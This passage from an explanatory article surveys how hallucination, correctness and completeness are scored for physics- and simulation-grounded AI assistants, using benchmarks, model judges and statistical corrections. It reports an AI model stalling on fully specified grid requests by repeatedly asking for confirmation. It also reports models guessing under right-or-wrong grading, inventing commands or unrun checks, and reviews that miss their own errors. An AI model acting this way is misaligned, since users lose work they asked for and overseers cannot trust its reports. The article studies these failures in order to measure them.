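A judge can instead split a derivation into steps and score each one. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives each step 1, 0.5 or 0. It judges the model's own derivation because a problem often has several valid solutions.

*VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a model trained to score reasoning steps, describes three ways to combine the marks into one score: take the lowest mark, the last mark or the average. These can give very different scores for the same solution. Suppose a model calculates the cantilever's deflection in five steps. In the third it uses the formula for a beam supported at both ends, and the last two steps follow correctly from that formula. The model's answer is 0.2 mm, but the true deflection is 3.2 mm. The marks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.8, the last mark is 1 and the lowest is 0. The lowest mark suits this case best, but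 it would also give 0 to a solution whose only error was a harmless slip.

Step grading covers only the steps the model wrote down. An assistant that got its answer of 3.2 mm from a solver might add a textbook derivation it never used, and a perfect score for that derivation would not be evidence about the simulation run. The steps that matter for this assistant, such as how it described the supports to the solver, are mostly in its log.

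### Physics the model cannot have memorised

Correct steps may also come from memory, since standard derivations appear many times in a model's training data. One way round this is to change the laws of physics. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built DiscoverPhysics, a set of 22 simulated worlds in which a model has to discover unfamiliar laws of motion. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, describes three worlds in everyday language:

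- In the *F = mv* world, force sets an object's velocity and not its acceleration. A pushed block moves at full speed at once and stops the moment the push ends.
- Aristotelian mechanics is a real historical theory in which heavier bodies fall faster and every substance moves towards its natural place.
- In Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds.

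The model never sees the laws themselves. It works through four stages, each in a fresh session that contains only what it wrote in earlier stages and any new material:

1. Induction: the model reads 10 to 12 observations and proposes rules that explain them.
2. Formulation: it rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. Prediction: it applies the rules to new situations.
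4. Review: it looks for errors in its own earlier work.

Two language models judged each stage, and a human settled their disagreements. A trial passed if the model succeeded at the first three stages. In the first two worlds its set of rules also had to be concise and well organised. Zhang ran each model five times in each world:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
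|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F = mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Some failures are clearly recall. In four of its five *F = mv* trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to the ordinary law, *F = ma*, even though the observations contradicted it. Other failures have less to do with physics. GPT-5.5 got the content of the *F = mv* world right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. On content alone, 9 of the 15 trials in that world passed. Zhang also banned standard physics terms, and one Aristotelian trial failed partly because Claude Opus 4.7 described bodies as "denser".

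In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, typically because the model assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed. If energy fell by 1% per second, a swing's amplitude would fall by only about 0.5% per second, because energy depends on the square of the amplitude. A 10 cm swing would then still measure 6 cm after 100 seconds, instead of the correct 3.7 cm. The perfect record on direction is less impressive than it looks, because a model that noticed only that everything shrinks would probably have matched it.

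The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported no error. Zhang acknowledges that five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models, but this result is a good reason not to count a model's review of its own answer as a check.

### Checks that need no reference answer

A program can test some physics without knowing the right answer. Four common checks would apply to the beam as follows:

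| Check | What it tests on the beam | Does it catch "doubling the length would double the deflection"? |
|---|---|---|
| Units | $PL^3/EI$ comes out in metres, while $PL^2/EI$ has no unit at all | No, because the claim contains no formula |
| Conservation and balance | The wall must push up with 1 kN and resist a moment of 2 kN·m | No, because the claim does not mention forces |
| Limiting case | The deflection must approach zero as the length does | No, because it would do so under the false claim too |
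| Sign of the effect | A longer beam must sink further | No, because the claim has the direction right |

The false claim passes all four. Like the 23 Decay World predictions, it has the right direction but the wrong size. To catch it, the judge has to rerun the solver with a length of 4 m and everything else unchanged. The solver returns 25.6 mm, not the 6.4 mm that the claim implies. The same method works for any claim about the effect of changing an input, provided the simulator accepts the new input. It takes one extra run per claim.

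The checks that take less work are still worth running, because strong models make the errors they catch. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about whether a material would be superconducting. The question allowed the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero, which would make superconductivity impossible, but GPT-5.6-Sol overlooked this limit in all four attempts. In another problem, the model copied a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity in three of its four attempts.

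A sign check needs an agreed convention, however. One grader rejected a model's formula that used a minus sign to show that a force was attractive, where the reference gave only the force's size. A physicist judged the two answers equivalent.

### Expert ratings and the crystallization study

Experts can judge things these programs cannot, such as whether an assumption is sensible or a trend is plausible, but their ratings are less repeatable. When two physicists reviewed the same question for Ansari and colleagues, they agreed 71% of the time on whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault.

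*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* uses expert ratings to score correctness. The system runs on GPT-4o and advises on crystallization, in which drug makers turn a dissolved ingredient into solid crystals. Two senior specialists reviewed answers to five tasks from four versions of the system. They rated correctness from 1 to 5 according to how well the results and reasoning matched their own experience. A program also counted vague expressions.

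| Version | Correctness | Vague expressions per 1,000 words | Precision of simulator calls | Recall of simulator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.1 | 13.7 | 94% | 64% |
| Without the step that analyses the user's requirements | 3.4 | 17.7 | 65% | 69% |
| Without the simulator | below 3.0 | 51.3 | not applicable | not applicable |
| GPT-4o alone | below 3.0 | 57.1 | not applicable | not applicable |

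The specialists clearly preferred the answers that used the simulator, but it is harder to tell how much better the physics was. Scores for the two versions without a simulator are given only as "below 3.0", which the specialists treated as unusable because the answers were too vague. The correctness rating therefore seems to include specificity as well as physics. The specialists also read the full reasoning, so they could presumably tell which answers came with simulations. With five tasks, a single answer can noticeably shift an average.

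Precision is the share of simulator calls that were appropriate, and recall is the share of necessary calls that the system made. The full system rarely made a pointless call, but it skipped more than a third of the calls the specialists considered necessary. Without the requirements step, it made 30 calls instead of 17, and many more of them were pointless. Precision and recall don't measure whether the system interpreted the results correctly.

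The count of vague expressions does not measure correctness. For example, "The tip sinks 32 mm" contains no vague expressions but is wrong by a factor of ten. The count also penalizes honest statements of uncertainty, because the list of vague expressions includes "if", "would" and ranges such as "5 to 10 °C". The false claim about the beam's length would score better on this measure if the assistant removed the word "would".

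In one pair of printed answers, the user wants crystals with a median size of 50 µm, and the current cooling rate is 5.25 °C per hour. GPT-4o alone suggests that this rate may produce smaller crystals and that slowing it to about 3 °C per hour could produce larger ones. The full system gives the opposite advice, to cool even faster than 5.25 °C per hour, and reports that crystals in its simulations were larger at 5.25 than at 3.0. Its answer is more specific and is supported by simulations, but the system compared only those two rates and recommends one outside that range.

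To settle the disagreement, a judge would need the output of both runs, because the printed answer gives no crystal size for either cooling rate. The judge would also need the duration and final temperature of each run. The full system reports that more solid formed at the faster rate. If both runs lasted equally long, the faster one ended colder, so more of the ingredient would have crystallized, which could have made the crystals larger. Repeating the runs to the same final temperature would separate the effect of cooling faster from that of cooling further.

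The advice to cool faster than 5.25 °C per hour needs support from runs at higher rates. Faster cooling speeds up the growth of existing crystals and the formation of new ones, and more new crystals leave less material for each. The trend could therefore reverse at some rate above 5.25 °C per hour, and two data points are not enough to find where.

Even then, the judge would know only what happens in the simulator, which combines physical equations with parameters fitted to data. The result may not hold for real crystals if those data did not cover such cooling rates, and confirming it would require a laboratory measurement. The simulator is proprietary, so an outside judge would need its owner's help to make even the first of these runs.

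## How is completeness scored, and what does it cost in false claims?

Completeness is the share of the points a good answer must contain that the answer does contain:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{required points in the answer}}{\text{all required points}}$$

The beam assistant gave the deflection and the peak stress but left out the comparison with the length/500 limit, so its completeness is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The false claim about doubling the length and the invented mesh check don't affect this score.

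### Writing, weighting and matching the points

The usual method dates from 2003, when assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used it to grade long answers. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the method and a version that a language model can run. The required points, which they call nuggets, are facts small enough for an assessor to decide whether an answer contains them. The automated version has three steps:

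1. GPT-4o reads documents related to the question and builds a list of up to 30 points, each no longer than 12 words.
2. It labels a point "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if the point is useful but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
3. GPT-4o then reads the answer to be graded and decides whether it contains each point fully, partly or not at all.

The main score, strict vital recall, ignores the optional points and gives no credit for partial matches:

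$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital points fully in the answer}}{\text{all vital points}}$$

For the beam, the list might look like this:

| Point | Label | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The tip sinks 3.2 mm | Vital | Fully |
| The peak stress is 24 MPa | Vital | Fully |
| The deflection is within the 4 mm limit | Vital | No |
| The peak stress is about a tenth of the steel's yield strength | Okay | Partly |

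The last match is partial because the answer gives both stresses but doesn't compare them. Strict vital recall is 67%, and strict recall over all four points is 50%. Two labels express importance only coarsely. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a finer method that combines several assessors' ratings, so a point counts for more if more assessors consider it important.

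The credit given for partial matches can change a score a great deal. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists five points for a question about the social impact of sport. Three are vital, and the sample answer fully contains one of them and partly contains the other two. Its strict vital recall is therefore 33%, but half credit for partial matches would make it 67%.

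Human assessors and models also differ in what they label as partly present. When Pradeep and colleagues gave both the same human-edited points, human assessors labeled 35.6% fully present and 6.6% partly present, while GPT-4o labeled 27.2% fully present and 18.7% partly present. A strict score from GPT-4o would therefore be lower for the same answers.

Automatic scoring is more reliable for ranking systems than for judging single answers. Across 45 sets of answers from different systems, fully automatic scoring produced a similar ranking to scoring with human-edited points and human matching (a Kendall correlation of 0.887, where 1 means identical rankings). For rankings on individual questions, the average correlation fell to 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the points and GPT-4o did only the matching. Editing the points took about an hour per question, compared with about two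 and a half hours to write them from scratch.

For a simulation-grounded assistant, the points would have to come from a reference run or an expert, since no document contains the deflection of this beam. Each point should also include the correct value, as in "States that the tip sinks 3.2 mm", because an assistant that swapped width and depth and reported 12.8 mm would get full credit for "States how far the tip sinks".

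### More points, more chances to be wrong

Completeness reaches its maximum when an answer includes every required point, whereas a count of unique true claims, which Xu and colleagues call informativeness, has no maximum. The beam assistant could raise its count by adding the deflection halfway along the beam, the bending moment at the wall and the weight of the steel, and still not tell the user whether the beam meets its limit.

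Recall can also reward length, but only until the answer has covered every point. An assistant that can't predict which points will be graded can improve its expected score by including everything that might count. TREC limits answers to 400 words, and Upadhyay and colleagues separately check whether the document cited for each sentence supports that sentence. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) also reports a claim-level hallucination rate alongside recall of vital points, for an assistant at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois.

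Suppose a question has ten required points. System A makes four claims, all true, and each covers one point. System B makes the same four claims and six more. Four of the extra claims are true and cover one new point each, and the other two are false. The F1 score in the last row is the harmonic mean of factuality $F$ and completeness $C$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2FC}{F + C}$$

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
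| True claims | 4 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Hallucination-free | Yes | No |
| Factuality | 100% | 80% |
| Completeness | 40% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A is better on both measures of false claims, while B is better on completeness and F1. B covers four more points than A but makes two more false claims. Its F1 is higher, but F1 gives factuality and completeness equal weight, whatever the consequences of a false claim. Someone collecting ideas for a design might prefer B and check its claims later. An engineer about to approve the design might prefer A, because anyone who knows what to ask can at least notice the missing points.

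### When declining is the better answer

System A leaves out six points without comment. An assistant can also abstain openly by declining to answer or saying that information is missing. It should do this, for example, when the user has not described the beam's supports.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". They argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess. Under such grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should answer even if $p$ is tiny.

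Developers compete on these benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that training and selection favour models that guess when they don't know the answer. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The arithmetic behind their argument is certain, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. The argument also applies to models with a search tool, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. The same would be true when a simulator run fails.

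Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, the expected score from answering is

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 3$, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

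Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold $t$ first, then set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They also want the test instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious model ranks above a bold one could depend on a penalty that neither was given.

The rule can also be used to choose between the two systems above. If each true claim earns 1 point and each false claim loses $\lambda$ points, A scores 4 and B scores $8 - 2\lambda$. B scores higher when the penalty is 1, they tie at 2, and A scores higher at 3. They tie at 2 because four of B's six extra claims were true, and that share (67%) equals the confidence threshold for that penalty.

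Choosing $\lambda$ is harder than applying it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a mistake, which varies with the problem and the user.

A model can also abstain too often. In a small test by Shamseldein, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation on eight fully specified grid requests and never ran the study. Those replies would still score 100% on a hallucination-free rate.

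### Questions the documents cannot answer

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied a penalty to three commercial retrieval systems. They asked every system each question in SimpleQA-Verified three times. The set has 1,000 short factual questions with one checked answer each. All three retrieval systems searched the same 1,000 web documents, one for each question. The baseline was GPT-5.4 without retrieval.

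The document turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and do Rosario and colleagues kept these questions as "canaries", which test whether a system admits that its documents contain no answer. For the beam assistant, a canary might be a question about metal fatigue, which a simple elastic solver does not calculate.

Three language models from different companies judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the system was more than 80% likely to be right. The systems did not know the scoring rule. Any answer to a canary lost 4 points, even if it was right, because the documents did not contain the answer. This rule did not apply to the baseline, which had no documents.

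| System | Right, of all questions | Abstained | Right, when it answered | Canaries answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | exempt | −1.933 |

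The retrieval systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed far more in how often they abstained, especially on canaries. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials (18 questions, three times each) and got 33 right (62%), well below the 80% accuracy above which answering scores better than abstaining. The baseline was wrong so often that it would have scored higher by declining every question.

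Gemini had the most right answers, but OpenAI's system had the highest penalized score at each of the four penalties tested, from 1 to 9. Gemini was second at a penalty of 4 and fell behind CustomGPT.ai at 9. These rankings depend partly on how canaries are scored. The canary rule mixes factuality with faithfulness because it scores a true but unsupported answer as false. If right answers to canaries counted as right, the published figures imply that Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1, by 0.938 to 0.929, and would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai at 9.

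CustomGPT.ai abstained about 334 times, and 289 of those were on questions whose answers were in the documents. In 258 of the 289 cases, its search had returned no sources. Abstaining was reasonable given what the search had found, but the user still didn't get an available answer.

Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, though they disclose this and have released their logs. They found afterwards that the OpenAI and Gemini systems had been told to decline when the documents had no answer, while CustomGPT.ai had not. That instruction makes Gemini's 98.1% more striking, but it also means the abstention rates come from different conditions. The study has only 18 canaries, which the researchers discovered by accident, and that is too few to separate OpenAI from CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between Gemini and the other two is far too large to be chance.

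### What a single mark hides

Some evaluations fold correctness and completeness into one mark. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity*, did this for technology computer-aided design (TCAD), the simulation of how semiconductor devices are made and how they behave. They trained TcadGPT, a small model based on Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1.5 million synthetic questions and answers. Experts wrote a benchmark of 264 questions with reference answers, and graders marked each response by hand under two rules:

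- A response to a question about instructions is correct only if it gives commands or code that the user can run directly.
- A response to a question about principles is correct only if it matches the reference conclusion with "sufficient completeness" for practical use.

| Model | Correct alone | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| TcadGPT | 85.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52.3% | not tested |
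| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 58.0% |

GPT-4o scored 46.6% overall, and most of its failures were probably about the software rather than semiconductor physics. It scored 90.9% on questions about physical models, close to TcadGPT's 93.9%, but only 15.0% on questions about the visualization program.

Even a score for one category can mislead, because an answer that doesn't address the question gets the same mark as one that states false physics. An early version of TcadGPT scored 10.6% on the physical-model questions, largely because it answered them with simulator commands instead of explanations.

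Because the benchmark marks answers only as right or wrong, it also treats fabrication like any other failure. When asked how to define a new dopant (an impurity that changes how a semiconductor conducts), one version of TcadGPT invented a command. When asked for the equations behind two types of simulation, it cited "Equation 12" and "Equation 48", although nothing in the conversation had those numbers. With retrieval, TcadGPT answered the same question with equations 36 and 38, numbers it had copied from the retrieved manuals. Unlike the earlier numbers, these had a source, but they were useless to someone who wanted to see the equations.

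Neither grading rule mentions false statements added to an otherwise correct response, so a grader could pass an answer that matched the reference conclusion but reported a check that nobody had run.

With retrieval, DeepSeek V3 gave about 45 more correct answers out of 264. Some of the gain may have come from inventing fewer commands, and some from completing explanations that had been true but too incomplete to pass. The marks do not separate the two, so they cannot establish whether retrieval reduced fabrication. Graders could have found out by recording whether each response failed because of a false statement, an invented command or reference, or a missing point.

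## Who decides whether a claim is false?

People marked the TCAD answers by hand, which is feasible for a benchmark of 264 questions. An evaluation that splits thousands of long answers into atomic claims usually needs an automated judge, such as a second language model or an ordinary program. Every kind of judge makes mistakes, and those mistakes affect the score.

| Judge | What it can check | Cost | Typical mistakes |
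|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Whether an assumption is sensible, a trend plausible or an omission serious | High for every answer | Disagrees with other experts, and can't spot an invented run without the log |
| Language model | Any claim in prose, against whatever text it receives | Low | Accepts fluent but wrong prose, and misses errors that only the source would reveal |
| Program | Numbers, units and events in the log | High to write, almost nothing to run | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, and misses anything its rules don't cover |

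Short-term expert consulting usually costs several hundred dollars an hour, according to *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025). This is one reason panels are small. The crystallization study, for example, had only two specialists. Experts are also an imperfect standard, since Ansari and colleagues' physicists disagreed with one another.

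Programs judge consistently but can be too coarse to recognize partly correct work. Wang, Negrut and colleagues (2024) point out in *SimBench* that omitting one parameter can make a simulation script fail its test and score zero, even if the rest is nearly right.

### How much agreement is chance?

Researchers usually check a cheap judge by comparing its labels with an expert's on a sample of claims. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of claims that both label the same way, but it is misleading when false claims are rare.

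Suppose an expert labels 100 claims and finds 5 false. Judge A flags no claims, and Judge B flags 7, including 4 of the 5 false ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged, of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| True claims flagged, of 95 | 0 | 3 |
| Raw agreement with the expert | 95% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.65 |

Judge A is useless, yet its raw agreement is almost as high as Judge B's. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach if each handed out its labels at random, in the same proportions as before. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

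$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The expert calls 95% of claims true and Judge B calls 93% true, so by chance both would say "true" for 0.95 × 0.93 of the claims and "false" for 0.05 × 0.07. These add up to 0.887, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

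The 95.8% agreement in an audit of SimulRAG's judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the audited claims were false.

Kappa also has a weakness, since it depends on how common errors are. If half the claims had been false and Judge B had made mistakes at the same rates, its kappa would have been about 0.77. Some researchers prefer AC2, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reports an average AC2 of 0.919 between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and eight experts who rated the quality of 600 questions. For simple true-or-false labels, however, AC2 would be about 0.95 for both Judge A and Judge B. An AC2 of 0.919 is therefore not comparable with a kappa of 0.919, and it may be high partly because most of the questions were good.

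Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is more informative. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it does not flag. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, while Judge B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 97%.

### ChemCrow: four chemists against GPT-4

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of experts with a model judge in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They built ChemCrow, which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 tools for jobs such as searching the literature, predicting reactions and planning the synthesis of a molecule. They gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, which they told to act as an expert chemist.

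Four expert chemists rated answers from ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. A GPT-4 judge called EvaluatorGPT also assessed the answers. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, while EvaluatorGPT preferred plain GPT-4. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, the chemists gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy, against 4.79 for plain GPT-4.

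Bran and colleagues found that the judge typically based its grades on fluency and apparent completeness. Plain GPT-4 wrote smoother answers, but they contained invented chemistry that readers could spot only by reading closely. The chemists preferred plain GPT-4 only on easier tasks, such as synthesising paracetamol, where it could rely on memorised training data.

Bran and colleagues prompted EvaluatorGPT to grade only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, while the chemists also rated the chemistry itself. EvaluatorGPT was the same model that had written the plain answers, so it probably lacked the knowledge to catch its own errors. The chemists supplied 56 ratings for each system, but these covered only 14 tasks.

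Bran and colleagues first reported that the chemists favoured ChemCrow on all three criteria. Their published version (2024) describes the two systems as similar in reasoning quality, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. The chemists' preference rested on accuracy and completeness. The published version concludes that model judges could not yet replace experts on scientific tasks that require real-world knowledge.

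### Are current model judges better?

Current judges agree with experts much more closely, at least on some technical work. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of decisions by GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1 without seeing the models' labels. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another on all three kinds of decision. *PRBench* (2025) reports a similar result for professional tasks outside physics, with a kappa of 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts and 0.589 between experts.

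When experts disagree with each other, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that it judges correctly. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the correlation between their scores averaged 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43, so the choice of judge matters. Astra matched the experts on every criterion except soundness, where the experts also agreed least with each other. Soundness is probably the closest of the six criteria to physics-reasoning correctness.

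The evidence from physics marking is mixed. For *PHYSELITE*, Xu and colleagues averaged the marks given by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. In modern physics, these averages differed from the human marks by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one disagreement, the human marker accepted an entropy formula in a thermodynamics solution without further derivation. The disagreement was over how much explanation the step needed, not whether the physics was correct.

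*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that models' marking errors on handwritten solutions were not evenly spread above and below the human marks, so averaging over many answers does not cancel them out. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares structured questions, essays and plots, and warns that good average agreement can hide large disagreements on individual answers. Because validity varies by task, a model that judges exam solutions well still needs testing on an assistant's prose.

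Giving a judge model the source text may improve its accuracy more than switching to a different model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on the same claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge was more accurate with the source than any judge was without it.

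Their data came from general text, not physics, but the beam assistant's invented mesh check is just as hard to spot without the log. The judge may not need the whole log, though. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

A judge without the source can also make answers worse if the assistant acts on its comments. In a test of instruction following, answers met 84% of requirements before the model revised them using such comments and 70% afterward. When the model was told to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%. Kumar and colleagues work for the company Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the numerical thresholds they had set in advance. Still, showing judges the source had a large effect that was consistent across all three.

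Judges can also agree on a ranking but differ in strictness. The *SimBench* judges are three GPT models that grade simulation code against an expert's rubric. Wang and colleagues tuned the judges' instructions using five expert scripts, with common bugs planted in five copies of each. The judges then graded code from 33 models. Their scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.95, but the most lenient judge averaged 39.1 out of 100 and the strictest averaged 32.3. A developer who changed judges between two versions of an assistant could mistake the difference in strictness for an improvement in the assistant.

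Two recent designs involve experts without asking them to label everything. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate computer screens, accepts a judge only if it is accurate enough on an expert-labelled test, and reports the judge's accuracy beside every hallucination rate. *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to score answers to 471 chemistry questions, then has experts review the results and overrule the model where they disagree with it.

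None of these studies repeats the test that EvaluatorGPT failed, which was to choose between a fluent answer written without tools and a more accurate one written with them. Current judges would probably do better, but researchers who compare a simulation-grounded assistant with a no-tool baseline should test their judge on answers from both.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate of false claims from the rate that the judge flags. The flagged claims are a mixture of false claims that the judge caught and true claims that it flagged by mistake:

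$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count correct answers instead of false claims, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Anyone who takes the two rates from another study has to check whether that study counts correct answers or false claims.

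Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 compares a plain model with a simulation-grounded assistant:

| | Plain model | With simulator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged by the judge | 10% | 6% | 40% |
| Corrected rate of false claims | 6.7% | 1.3% | 80% |

The judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, so even a perfect assistant would appear to have an error rate of 5%. For the assistant with the simulator, more than four fifths of the flags are false alarms. False alarms hide most of the relative difference between the two systems.

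The correction is only as accurate as its estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set of claims that experts have also labelled. Suppose that set contains 100 true and 100 false claims, and the judge has labelled enough test claims to make chance variation in the flagged rates negligible. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected 1.3% a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 7%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from the true claims, so reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,200 labelled true claims.

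The difference between the two systems can be estimated more precisely. If the judge makes false alarms at the same rate for both, an error in the estimate of that rate cancels out, and the difference of 5.3 points has a margin of error of only about 0.6 points.

### When the correction fails

The formula is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the judge is then no better than chance and the denominator is close to zero. It can also return an impossible rate. If the judge above had flagged only 4% of claims, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. Researchers usually report such a result as zero, but it may mean that the estimated specificity is wrong.

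The most serious problem for comparisons is that the judge's error rates can differ between systems. Suppose the judge above too readily accepts any claim that mentions a simulation. For the assistant with the simulator, it catches only 50% of false claims and wrongly flags only 1% of true ones. The same 6% of flagged claims now implies that 10.2% of the assistant's claims are false, which is worse than the plain model's 6.7%. A researcher who used one pair of error rates for both systems would instead report an 80% improvement.

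Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The answer key showed that Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
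| Formula, with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made an already wrong result much worse. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the experts' labels for each model and uses the judge's scores only to refine them. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

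*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives the Rogan–Gladen formula and alternatives to it, but no formula makes up for a judge this poor. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if they are low or differ between models. Experts therefore have to label a sample of the simulation-grounded assistant's answers and a separate sample from the no-tool baseline.

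### Programs that read the log

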